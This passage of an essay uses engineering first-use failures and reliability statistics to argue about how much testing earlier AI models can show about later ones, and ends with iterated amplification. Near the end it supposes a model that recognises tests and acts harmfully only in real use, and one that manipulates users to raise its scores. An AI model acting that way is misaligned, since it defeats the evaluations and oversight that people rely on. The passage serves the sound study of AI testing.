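The Space Shuttle's first orbital flight, on 12 April 1981, carried two astronauts. NASA had decided years earlier that this flight would have a crew. This was a bolder form of all-up testing than Apollo's, since the first two Saturn Vs flew without one.

NASA tested the Space Shuttle extensively before its first orbital flight. *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, by Young, Underwood and colleagues, reports 46,000 hours of wind tunnel testing, against a planned 32,000. According to NASA, a carrier aircraft released a prototype, *Enterprise*, for five crewed glides and landings in 1977, and engineers tested the main engines in Mississippi and the solid rocket motors in Utah. The orbital flight would still be the first time the boosters ignited under a complete vehicle and the first time any winged craft returned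 from orbit.

*Columbia* landed safely after a little more than two days. Young and colleagues found excellent agreement between its predicted and actual aerodynamics over most of the speed range on the first four flights. But the first flight came closer to serious trouble than was apparent from the landing.

When the boosters ignited, a pressure wave hit the vehicle. Engineers had predicted the wave from calculations and scale models but underestimated how strongly the orbiter would respond. Wu and Zipay report in *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment* (2021) that instruments in the cockpit recorded vertical accelerations between −2 g and +3.5 g. A strut that held a propellant tank in the nose buckled and stayed bent. Wu and Zipay's calculations suggest that two other struts may have buckled and sprung back, leaving no damage for inspectors to find.

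The wave also hit the body flap, a hinged surface beneath the engines. According to FOX 9's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, it forced the flap well past the point where engineers would have expected hydraulic damage, and nobody knew at the time. Spaceline's *STS-1 Fact Sheet* counts 16 lost heat-resistant tiles and 148 damaged ones. For the second flight, NASA strengthened the struts and sprayed more water at the launch pad to weaken the wave.

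Early in re-entry, the orbiter's nose also tended to pitch up more than predicted, and the body flap had to deflect twice as far as expected to balance it. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, traced this to the effect of heat on air. At such speeds the shock wave around the vehicle heats the air until its molecules break apart, which changes how the gas responds to compression. The ratio of specific heats, which describes this response, is 1.4 for ordinary air but fell to about 1.14 close to the orbiter. This made the pressure under the rear of the vehicle lower than the wind tunnels had indicated, which caused the nose to pitch up.

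More testing in the same wind tunnels would not have revealed this, because the gas in them did not behave like the hot air of re-entry. Brauckmann and colleagues reproduced the effect both with a heavier gas and with a computer model that included the chemistry of hot air. A similar model in *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) came within 10 percent of the flap's actual deflections.

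Engineers had considered the effect before the flight, but their data were uncertain, so they kept their best estimate and widened the allowed error around it. The flap did have enough travel to compensate. Widening the allowed error is a sensible way to handle a gap in a theory, but it works only if someone knows the gap exists.

Thirty years after the first Shuttle flight, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's end-of-program risk model, which drew on lessons from two fatal accidents, to earlier flights. It estimated that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of losing the vehicle and crew. By STS-133, one of the last flights, the estimate was 1 in 90 (Orr, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, 2015). A newspaper report reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9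 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. It adds that managers at the time had believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares Hamlin's figures for the Shuttle with older predictions. One early analysis had put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but another had put it at 1 in 35, within a factor of about three of the later estimate. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in 2011, was therefore not quite right when he said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", though the harder problem would have been telling which analysis to believe.

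The retrospective figures also come from a model, and the flight record isn't enough to determine the risk precisely. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights, *Challenger*, on the 25th. If each of those flights had carried a 1 in 10 risk of loss, the chance of losing no more than one shuttle would have been about 27 percent.

Hamlin also found that the risk did not fall appreciably over those 25 flights. It fell in steps, after accidents had made its main causes obvious. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before a seal failure destroyed *Challenger*. The flights had exposed the weakness, but each safe landing made it easier to accept.

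Benjamin and colleagues explain why tests of separate parts missed the causes of both fatal accidents. In each, one part of the vehicle damaged another. Hot gas leaking from a booster struck the fuel tank on *Challenger*, and foam from the tank struck the wing on *Columbia* in 2003. Tests of the whole vehicle could have revealed such interactions, but enough of them to demonstrate a low risk would cost too much.

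Some of the software errors needed an even rarer combination of events. Orr, who had helped verify the flight software, reports that testers found 2,764 errors in it before the first flight, and estimates that about 55 of them could have killed a crew. The testers missed at least one error, which froze the main computers in September 1981 while astronauts were practicing an emergency landing in a simulator. The backup system took over in the simulator, but the same error had been aboard on the first flight. It occurred only if all three main engines failed, the last of them about one second after the one before, so an ordinary flight would never have revealed it.

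### Ariane 5 and the software of Ariane 4

Ariane 5, a new European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the cause in unusual detail, partly because searchers recovered the two failed units and engineers could read their memories.

The units were inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried an active one and a backup. Their design was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software, which had flown on that rocket without this kind of failure. Engineers had also tested the units in physical conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5. But the new rocket followed a different path, accelerating harder after liftoff and building up horizontal speed five times as fast.

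One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a hold in the last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked.

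During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value stayed below that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory but exceeded it on Ariane 5's, so the conversion failed.

The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This made sense if errors came from random hardware faults, since the backup could take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as measurements of the rocket's orientation. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

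People on the project had nearly prevented this failure. An analysis had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. To limit the computer's workload, engineers protected only four, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no one had to test the unit against it.

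A ground test could have caught the error. The supplier could have fed simulated flight signals to a unit, or the project could have included real units in its simulations of the complete flight. The project had originally intended to use real units, but in 1992 it chose software stand-ins, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests and the simulator could not produce precise enough signals for them. The board accepted the project's arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the software on a computer with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

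Ariane 4's clean record was accurate, but it came entirely from flights on which this error could not occur. The record also made the missing test seem less necessary. The board recommended that engineers identify and check every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values. The project had treated software as correct until something went wrong, and the board wanted engineers to treat it as faulty until the best available methods could show that it was correct.

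### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It had tested its first such device, Ivy Mike, in the same islands in 1952. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, Bravo used a different form of fuel from Mike's, which made it much smaller and lighter, and its designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017), and the fallout was far worse than scientists had predicted.

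In their calculation, the designers had assumed that one component of the fuel would add very little to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Ivy Mike could not have exposed the mistake because it used a different fuel. Repeating the calculation with the same assumption would have produced the same wrong answer.

Castle Bravo was itself a test on a remote atoll, and it still did serious harm. Precautions for a nuclear test depend on how large an explosion people expect, so underestimating the explosion also weakened the precautions. An AI developer faces a similar problem when it tests a strong model in a sealed computer environment. The environment has to contain the model given its actual capabilities, which the developer may have estimated from weaker models.

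### Suspension bridges up to Tacoma Narrows

Ariane 5 and Castle Bravo each broke clearly from their predecessors, whereas suspension bridges changed more gradually. Over several decades, engineers made spans longer and decks lighter and more slender, and the bridges generally stood. Better calculation methods seemed to justify going further, but they treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push, which the bridges could easily resist.

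The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide. It moved so much in the wind that people called it Galloping Gertie. The bridge was strong enough to withstand the steady push of a wind much faster than 40 miles per hour. But on 7 November, in a wind of about that speed, the deck began to twist, and the twisting grew until the main span fell into the water.

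Wind can also set a deck in motion, and the motion can then draw more energy from the wind. This effect had been too small to matter on heavier and stiffer bridges, so their success gave engineers little information about it. It grew as decks became more flexible. Engineers who compared a new bridge with the last one by span length could see a modest increase while the danger grew much faster. Some other suspension bridges of the 1930s had also moved noticeably in the wind without collapsing.

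Paul Sibly, then a doctoral student in London, and his supervisor A. C. Walker described a broader pattern in 1977. According to Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, they examined 143 structural accidents and found that prominent bridge collapses tended to reveal a weakness in a well-established type of bridge. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, discussed their work in American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) and elsewhere. Sibly was mainly interested in failure from "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures", a phrase American Scientist quotes from his thesis.

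Discover lists five collapses behind the theory: the Dee bridge in England in 1847, the Tay bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and the West Gate bridge in Melbourne in 1970. They are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Before the collapses, engineers had typically been building longer or more slender bridges, trusting their analysis more, or reducing the safety margin, often several at once. Petroski's explanation is partly that the people who introduce a new type of bridge worry about what might go wrong, and these worries fade as the type becomes familiar. His *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995) adds that engineers seem to have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as the century of bridge building that ended in the 1930s.

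This history gives some reason to doubt that AI developers will be safe if they keep each step small. Small steps help when problems appear early and people respond to them, but they help much less when an effect that nobody measures grows with every step and each success encourages a larger step.

### What separated the cases

Earlier work best predicted the first full use when a theory covered the new conditions, earlier tests could produce the failure that mattered, and the checks did not depend on assumptions carried over from a previous system.

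| | Theory covered the new conditions | Earlier tests could produce the relevant failure | Checks were independent of inherited assumptions | First full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy | Yes | Largely, through component tests and experiments | Yes, as there was no earlier bomb | Worked |
| Fat Man | Not well enough | Not before Trinity | Yes | Worked at Trinity, then in combat |
| Shuttle re-entry | Partly, with a known gap | No | Mostly | Landed safely, with twice the expected flap deflection |
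| Ariane 5 | Yes, but nobody applied it to the reused software | No | No | Lost |
| Castle Bravo | No | No | No, the forecast and the precautions shared an assumption | More than two and a half times the expected yield |
| Tacoma Narrows | No | No | No | Collapsed after four months |

Ariane 5 shows that a good theory is not enough. Its engineers could calculate the trajectory accurately, and the limit of a 16-bit number was well known, but nobody checked one against the other. At Castle Bravo the theory itself was incomplete, which is harder to guard against because you can't tell from a calculation that something is missing from it. The Los Alamos scientists knew that they did not understand Fat Man well enough, so they ran a full test. The Shuttle's aerodynamicists knew that their hot-air data were poor, so they allowed a margin for error. Engineers who know the limits of a theory can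 therefore partly compensate for them.

The amount of testing mattered less than whether the tests could produce the problems that appeared in first full use. The Shuttle program spent 46,000 hours in wind tunnels, and Ariane's reference units passed tests harsher than flight in every physical respect that engineers had thought of. Neither program reproduced the condition that caused the surprise, though in each case one well-chosen ground test could have. For Tacoma Narrows, too, engineers could have tested a flexible model in a wind tunnel, which became normal practice after the collapse.

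Inherited assumptions are the condition most relevant to a series of AI models. Each model gives developers more tests and a better idea of what tends to go wrong. But the tests, the training methods and the developers' expectations then all come from the same line of models, so a longer series adds evidence without making it more independent. This is much of the reason OpenAI's tests missed new failures in its long-running model. A remedy like the Ariane board's would help. People would list what each old test assumes about a model and check whether it is still true of the new one. This would catch only the assumptions people can identify, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

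### How much hand-picked cases can support

People remember these cases largely because something dramatic happened, so they cannot show how often a missing condition leads to failure. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years before Tacoma Narrows, followed the same general trend and is still in use.

The conditions are also easier to apply in hindsight. If a system passes its tests and then fails, the tests must have missed something, so the requirement that tests be able to produce the relevant failure is partly true by definition. The requirement is useful only if someone can say in advance which failure to look for. Ariane's engineers could have done that with the information they had. Castle Bravo's designers believed their theory covered the new device, and would probably have said beforehand that they met the first condition.

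The cases also don't show that meeting all three conditions is enough. Only Little Boy clearly met them, and it was a single success with an unusually simple design. The conditions may not be necessary either, since Fat Man would probably have worked without the Trinity test.

The bridge pattern has had a closer approximation to a real test, because Petroski used it to make a forecast. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters* reports that in the 1990s he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. By 2004, his example for that point in the cycle was footbridges. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000, because its designers had allowed for the downward force of people walking but not the sideways force. An article published by the American Institute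 of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) extends the pattern to this case, though the bridge did not collapse and was not cable-stayed. After a highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this collapse "might still be in the range".

The Millennium Bridge fits the mechanism, since a neglected force became important in a new design. But the forecast was for a different type of bridge and a different kind of failure. If a footbridge that swayed and a highway bridge that fell seven years late both count as fitting the thirty-year cycle, the cycle is too loose to be useful for prediction. The mechanism is better supported than the timing, because engineers can check it in each case from the physics of the structure.

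The same goes for the three conditions. Ariane 501 shows that a perfect record on an earlier system can be useless as evidence about a new one, and Tacoma Narrows shows that many successful steps can lead to a collapse. Reviewers can use such examples to find good questions to ask about a particular safety case, but not to quantify the answers.

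## What statistics say about first attempts and about testing

Counting every first attempt of a certain kind avoids the bias toward famous cases, though somebody still has to decide which attempts to count. There are figures on how often new chips, rockets and chemical plants work the first time.

### Chips

A chip company cannot change a circuit once a factory has etched it into silicon. If the chip has a serious error, the company has to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing, called a respin. To avoid this, engineers simulate the design, run software on an emulated version of it and prove some of its properties mathematically. This verification takes up about half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

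Most first versions of a chip have to be revised and manufactured again anyway. Siemens, which sells verification software, sponsors a regular survey of chip engineers. A first version succeeds if it is functionally correct and manufacturable. The success rate was historically around 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. It was 32 percent in 2020, 24 percent in 2022 and 14 percent in 2024, as Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. In 2026 it was 5 percent, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

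The real decline may be less steep. Until 2022 Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including the members of its Verification Academy. In 2024 it switched to an outside provider that screened people for relevant experience, and Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against direct comparison across that change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, and the drop between them is too large for sampling error to explain. The 5 percent in 2026 is about 16 of the 320 participants who worked on the kinds of chip in question. However, more participants now work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

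Siemens also benefits when chipmakers worry about verification. The executive who called the 2024 drop "astonishing and shocking" was launching a set of verification tools. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, writes more cautiously that the data do not support any single explanation.

Many companies expect the first version to fail. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company in a hurry may reasonably send a design to the factory before it has finished looking for errors. The 5 percent figure therefore does not show how well chipmakers would do with only one chance.

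It does show that a complex new design can still have serious errors after a lot of checking, even though chip engineers have a detailed written specification to check against, which alignment researchers lack. Some of the errors appear only in the finished product. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail when their parts interact under real operating conditions, although every part is correct and the software starts up properly in emulation.

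### New rockets

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and needs to estimate how likely a new rocket is to fail while flying over people. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) counted launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Developers that had never had a successful launch failed 8 times in 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed 5 times in 18. To count as experienced, a developer needed only one earlier rocket that failed no more than a third of the time.

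The FAA's newer guidance, a 2025 draft titled *Probability of Failure Analysis*, uses a larger set of first and second flights of new rockets by new operators. The FAA divided them into three groups by whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand-new. One group stood out, with 10 failures in 14 flights.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) report that American developers with at least five previous successful launches failed on 15 of 151 first or second flights.

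| Flights counted | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 (FAA, 2005) | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Experienced developers, 1980–2002 (FAA, 2005) | 5 | 18 | 28% |
| New operators, first two flights (FAA draft) | 19 | 67 | 28% |
| The worst of the three groups in the row above | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Experienced US developers, first two flights, 1980–2017 (Cross and Vesely) | 15 | 151 | 10% |

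The failure rates depend heavily on definitions. New operators in the FAA's draft did as well as experienced ones in its earlier guide. Cross and Vesely got a low failure rate partly because they counted a rocket as new if it had a different upper stage or set of boosters, so their list includes nine versions of the Atlas V. Many of their "first flights" were small changes to a rocket that already worked. Some samples are also tiny. With 8 failures in 11 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from 39 to 94 percent.

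Experience seems to help a great deal, which supports the idea that developers learn something useful from a series of earlier systems. But experienced developers also tend to have more money and more demanding customers, and the counts cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effects of learning. The FAA also notes that developers who prefer to fail fast and fix problems afterwards generally have more failures on early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch.

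Engineers' risk models are a poor guide to a first flight. Cross and Vesely explain that these models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight have exposed most design and installation errors. On the first flight, the true probability of failure can be ten times higher. Later estimates of the Shuttle's early risk are consistent with this.

Statisticians can estimate a new rocket's chance of failure from the record of similar rockets, then update the estimate after each flight. The FAA's 2005 guide cites work by Guikema and Paté-Cornell as an example of this Bayesian approach. In Cross and Vesely's example, the estimated chance of failure starts at 1 in 7, falls to 1 in 14 after one success and reaches 1 in 75 after ten. It falls this fast because the calculation gives the starting estimate only about as much weight as one flight. If the history of other rockets had more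 weight, the same ten successes would lower the estimate much less.

### Process plants and untried steps

The rocket counts do little to explain why some first attempts go better than others. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) had more detailed data for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Their employer, the American research institute RAND, persuaded 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies to share confidential records on 44 plants. For 43 of these, the researchers could compare actual output with design capacity. They used average output for months seven to twelve after start-up, which leaves out most of the early problems.

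Twenty-two of the 43 plants ran below 85 percent of capacity, the minimum that planners usually assume. The nine plants with no commercially untried steps averaged 94 percent, while the rest averaged 66 percent. A "step" here is a stage of the process that changes the material physically or chemically, such as a reactor and its supporting equipment.

Merrow and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with four variables. Each untried step was associated with a loss of about 9.7 percentage points of capacity, holding the other variables constant. Output was also about 18 points lower in plants that processed solids, and lower in plants whose designers had struggled with waste handling.

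The number of untried steps in a plant predicted its output better than their share of all steps or of the budget. This is probably because the steps depend on one another, so a single failure can stop the whole plant. For example, if each untried step independently had a 90 percent chance of working, all five untried steps in a plant would work only 59 percent of the time. Adding proven steps would lower the share of untried steps but hardly change those odds.

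The fourth variable bears most directly on the value of predecessors. To size equipment, engineers need to know how much heat and material flows into and out of every step. They can base the equations for these flows on earlier commercial plants or on theory. For each additional ten percent of the equations that came from earlier plants, output was about 3.3 percentage points of capacity higher. The number of untried steps alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in output, and adding the source of the equations raised this to about 80 percent.

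So data from earlier plants was a better basis for design than theory, at least in industries where the theory was incomplete. The solids plants took only 26 percent of their equations from earlier plants and averaged 49 percent of capacity. Plants that handled liquids and gases took 69 percent and averaged 84 percent of capacity. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the theory of how solids behave was much more primitive than the theory for liquids and gases. AI developers also lack a good theory, so their situation is probably closer to that of the solids plants.

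Combining proven steps in a new way had no clear effect on the plants' output, though 43 plants may have been too few to detect a modest effect. The FAA is more cautious about rockets. Under its draft, earlier flights would count for less, or not at all, if a rocket combined proven stages that had never flown together. Both could be right, since the parts of a rocket affect each other violently and operators cannot pause a flight to make adjustments.

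The statistical model accounts for 90 percent of the variation in output, but that figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is. Merrow and colleagues chose its variables from about two dozen candidates and tested it on the same plants they had used to fit it. Their sample also included only plants that companies had built, so it left out projects that went so badly that their owners canceled them before construction.

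### What a clean test record can show

These counts describe what happened to other systems. A developer also has its own system's test record, and can use simple mathematics to work out how much evidence a clean record provides.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. Setting *e*⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

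A thousand clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. These rates are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower, but a clean record alone cannot show that it is.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how many times the system will be used. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about a hundred failures. If a single failure would be catastrophic, and the developer wants at most a 1 percent chance of one in those million uses, the rate has to be below about 1 in 100 million. Demonstrating that would take 300 million trials without a failure.

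Software for the most critical uses has faced even stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they began their work because some systems had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, testing that requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, it would still take 34 years.

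Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. It also considers a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions outvote any one that fails. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail together. But confirming their independence by experiment would take as much testing as measuring the program's reliability directly. In an extreme case, Ariane 5's active and backup units ran the same software and failed together. An AI developer who multiplied together the failure rates of several safeguards would also need to justify assuming that they fail independently.

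*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes between achieving a very low failure rate and demonstrating it. A program may be reliable enough even though nobody can show this by running it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

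AI developers can run tens of thousands of trials by running many copies of a model at once, but the trials have to be independent. If a developer writes 300 test situations and makes 100 small variations of each, and the model treats all the variations of a situation alike, the 30,000 trials count as only 300. The upper bound is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

### What test-and-fix cycles gain

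The 3/*n* rule applies to a system that nobody changes. In practice, people find and correct defects as they operate or test a system, so it should get better. The Aerospace Corporation, which predicts the reliability of US national security launches, calls this reliability growth.

In a simple model of testing, a system has a certain number of faults, each of which causes failures at its own steady rate, and engineers completely remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. After some period of testing, most of the common faults are gone. Very rare faults remain, but they seldom cause failures. The faults that matter most are those in between, which cause a failure about once in a period as long as the testing so far.

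A fault with failure rate *r* survives testing of length *t* with probability *e* to the power −*rt*, so on average it contributes *r* times that probability to the system's failure rate after testing. This contribution is greatest when *r* = 1/*t*, where it equals about 0.37/*t*. If a system starts with 100 faults and is tested for 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate afterwards is at most 100 × 0.37/10,000, or about one failure every 270 hours. After 100,000 hours it is at most about one every 2,700 hours. Fixing the faults found in testing makes the system much more reliable, but each tenfold reduction in this bound takes ten times as much testing.

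More elaborate reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures so far and project it forward. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require an impractical amount of testing. A curve that fits the common failures well gives little information about rare ones that have not happened yet.

Performance does improve with experience, though. Cross and Vesely found that failures became less frequent over a new rocket's first ten flights and after that occurred more or less at random. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that innovative process plants typically took four or five years to fix basic performance problems. A developer who could not fix and retry would get none of this improvement, which is the strongest statistical argument for being able to iterate on something.

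But the calculation assumes that each repair removes the fault without adding new ones, and that the system otherwise stays the same. Retraining an AI model to stop a particular failure may leave the fault in place or add others, and replacing the model with a more capable one changes the system. People may also need a strong reason to fix a fault, as the Shuttle's two fatal accidents showed.

### Gaining confidence from safe operation

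Developers often release a system cautiously and expand its use as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalized this practice mathematically for self-driving vehicles. They call it confidence bootstrapping, which is different from using one generation of AI to align the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes the approach as limiting exposure early on and making stronger predictions about a limited period ahead as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

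It relies on conservative Bayesian inference. As *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, the assessor starts with only a partial belief, such as 50 percent confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. The method assumes the worst case consistent with that belief, so the assessor doesn't have to say how likely each possible failure rate is if there is a fault. It then calculates the chance of passing a given number of future trials.

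The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to strike soon. Working through the algebra for an initial belief that the system may be free of faults gives these minimum chances of continued safe operation:

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | No failure over a future period as long as the past record | No failure over a future period one-tenth as long |
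|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 97% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 99.6% |

The chance of continued operation without failure is much lower if the assessor has no initial confidence that the system is fault-free. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that a long clean record will be followed by another clean period of the same length is only about 50 percent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the initial belief, which needs its own justification. That justification might come from how the developers built the system, from mathematical proof or from experience with similar systems.

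The table supports small steps, but a developer who doubles the total operating time in many small stages runs the same overall risk of failure from a hidden fault as one who doubles it all at once. The advantage of small stages is that the first failure happens while use is still limited, and people can then stop. This works well for a self-driving car company that starts with a few vehicles, but it doesn't help on a critical try.

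A similar question arises when developers change the system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues for applying evidence of safe operation to a changed version, assuming the change was an improvement. The FAA's draft has a rougher method, in which an analyst may give each earlier flight a weight between 0, for a completely different vehicle, and 1, for an equivalent one.

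The weight expresses carry-over as a number. If an AI developer had 30,000 failure-free trials on one model and gave them a weight of 0.1 for its successor, the trials would count as 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Choosing the weight is the hard part. A single weight also assumes that the old trials could have revealed every kind of failure that matters, at least occasionally. Ariane 4's flights, for example, could not have revealed the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5, so they should have been given zero weight for that fault.

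### When the trials differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure is the same in the trials as in real use. This can stop being true even if the system does not change. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, and only 30 of them involve some unusual situation. The results rule out an overall failure rate above 1 in 10,000, but for the unusual situation alone they rule out only rates above about 1 in 10. If real use changes so that half of all cases involve that situation, the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises to almost 5 percent.

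Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping a separate estimate for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for systems such as self-driving cars. They can then recalculate the overall risk when the mix of situations changes and see where they have too little data. This method works only for situations that somebody has thought to distinguish, and it gives no information about those with no trials.

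A system that can tell a test from real use violates the same assumption more seriously, and some AI models can recognize tests at least some of the time. Suppose a model would do something harmful with probability *p* whenever it has a real opportunity, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, only 1 in 100 trials provides any evidence about *p*. Then 30,000 trials without harm provide only as much evidence as 300 trials that the model doesn't recognize as tests, and the upper bound on *p* is 1 in 100.

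If the model recognizes every test, it will have a clean record whatever the value of *p*, so even a billion trials would put no limit on *p*. Engineers could collect more examples of an unusual situation, but extra trials help here only to the extent that the model mistakes them for real use. To calculate any bound, the developer would first need to know how often the model makes that mistake, and can't learn this from the number of passed tests.

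## Alignment methods that depend on a series of models

In several proposed alignment methods, one model helps people train or check the next, and people could not judge the later model's work without that help. A developer using one of these methods would need weaker models even if it considered them poor evidence about stronger ones.

These methods all address the difficulty of training a model on tasks where people can't easily recognize a good answer. Developers train a model by showing it good answers or by scoring its answers, and both require someone who can tell which answers are good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives examples such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough information to judge the work. Developers could instead score something easier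 to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a strong model might then learn to raise the score by manipulating users.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues propose building up the missing judgment gradually. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into easier questions and gives these to several copies of the current model. The person then combines the replies into an answer. Developers train the model to predict these combined answers, so that one copy learns to do what the person and several copies did together. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

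At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can delegate them and try slightly harder ones. At each stage, the amplified system should be modestly smarter than the model alone. If each question splits into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions, and the final model approximates the work of a very large team.

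The weaker model here is the same network earlier in training, and people may never use or study it separately. The method works only if, in every round, the questions can be divided into parts that copies of the model can answer separately, and a person using those copies answers better than one copy alone. In each round, the model must also reproduce the amplified answers accurately, including on every kind of smaller question it will receive later.

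Training a model to imitate good answers does not guarantee that it has good aims. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

Christiano and colleagues tried the basic method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a simple program in the person's place. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The training was therefore stable even though its target kept changing. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not show whether people can split up messy real problems.

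### Recursive reward modeling

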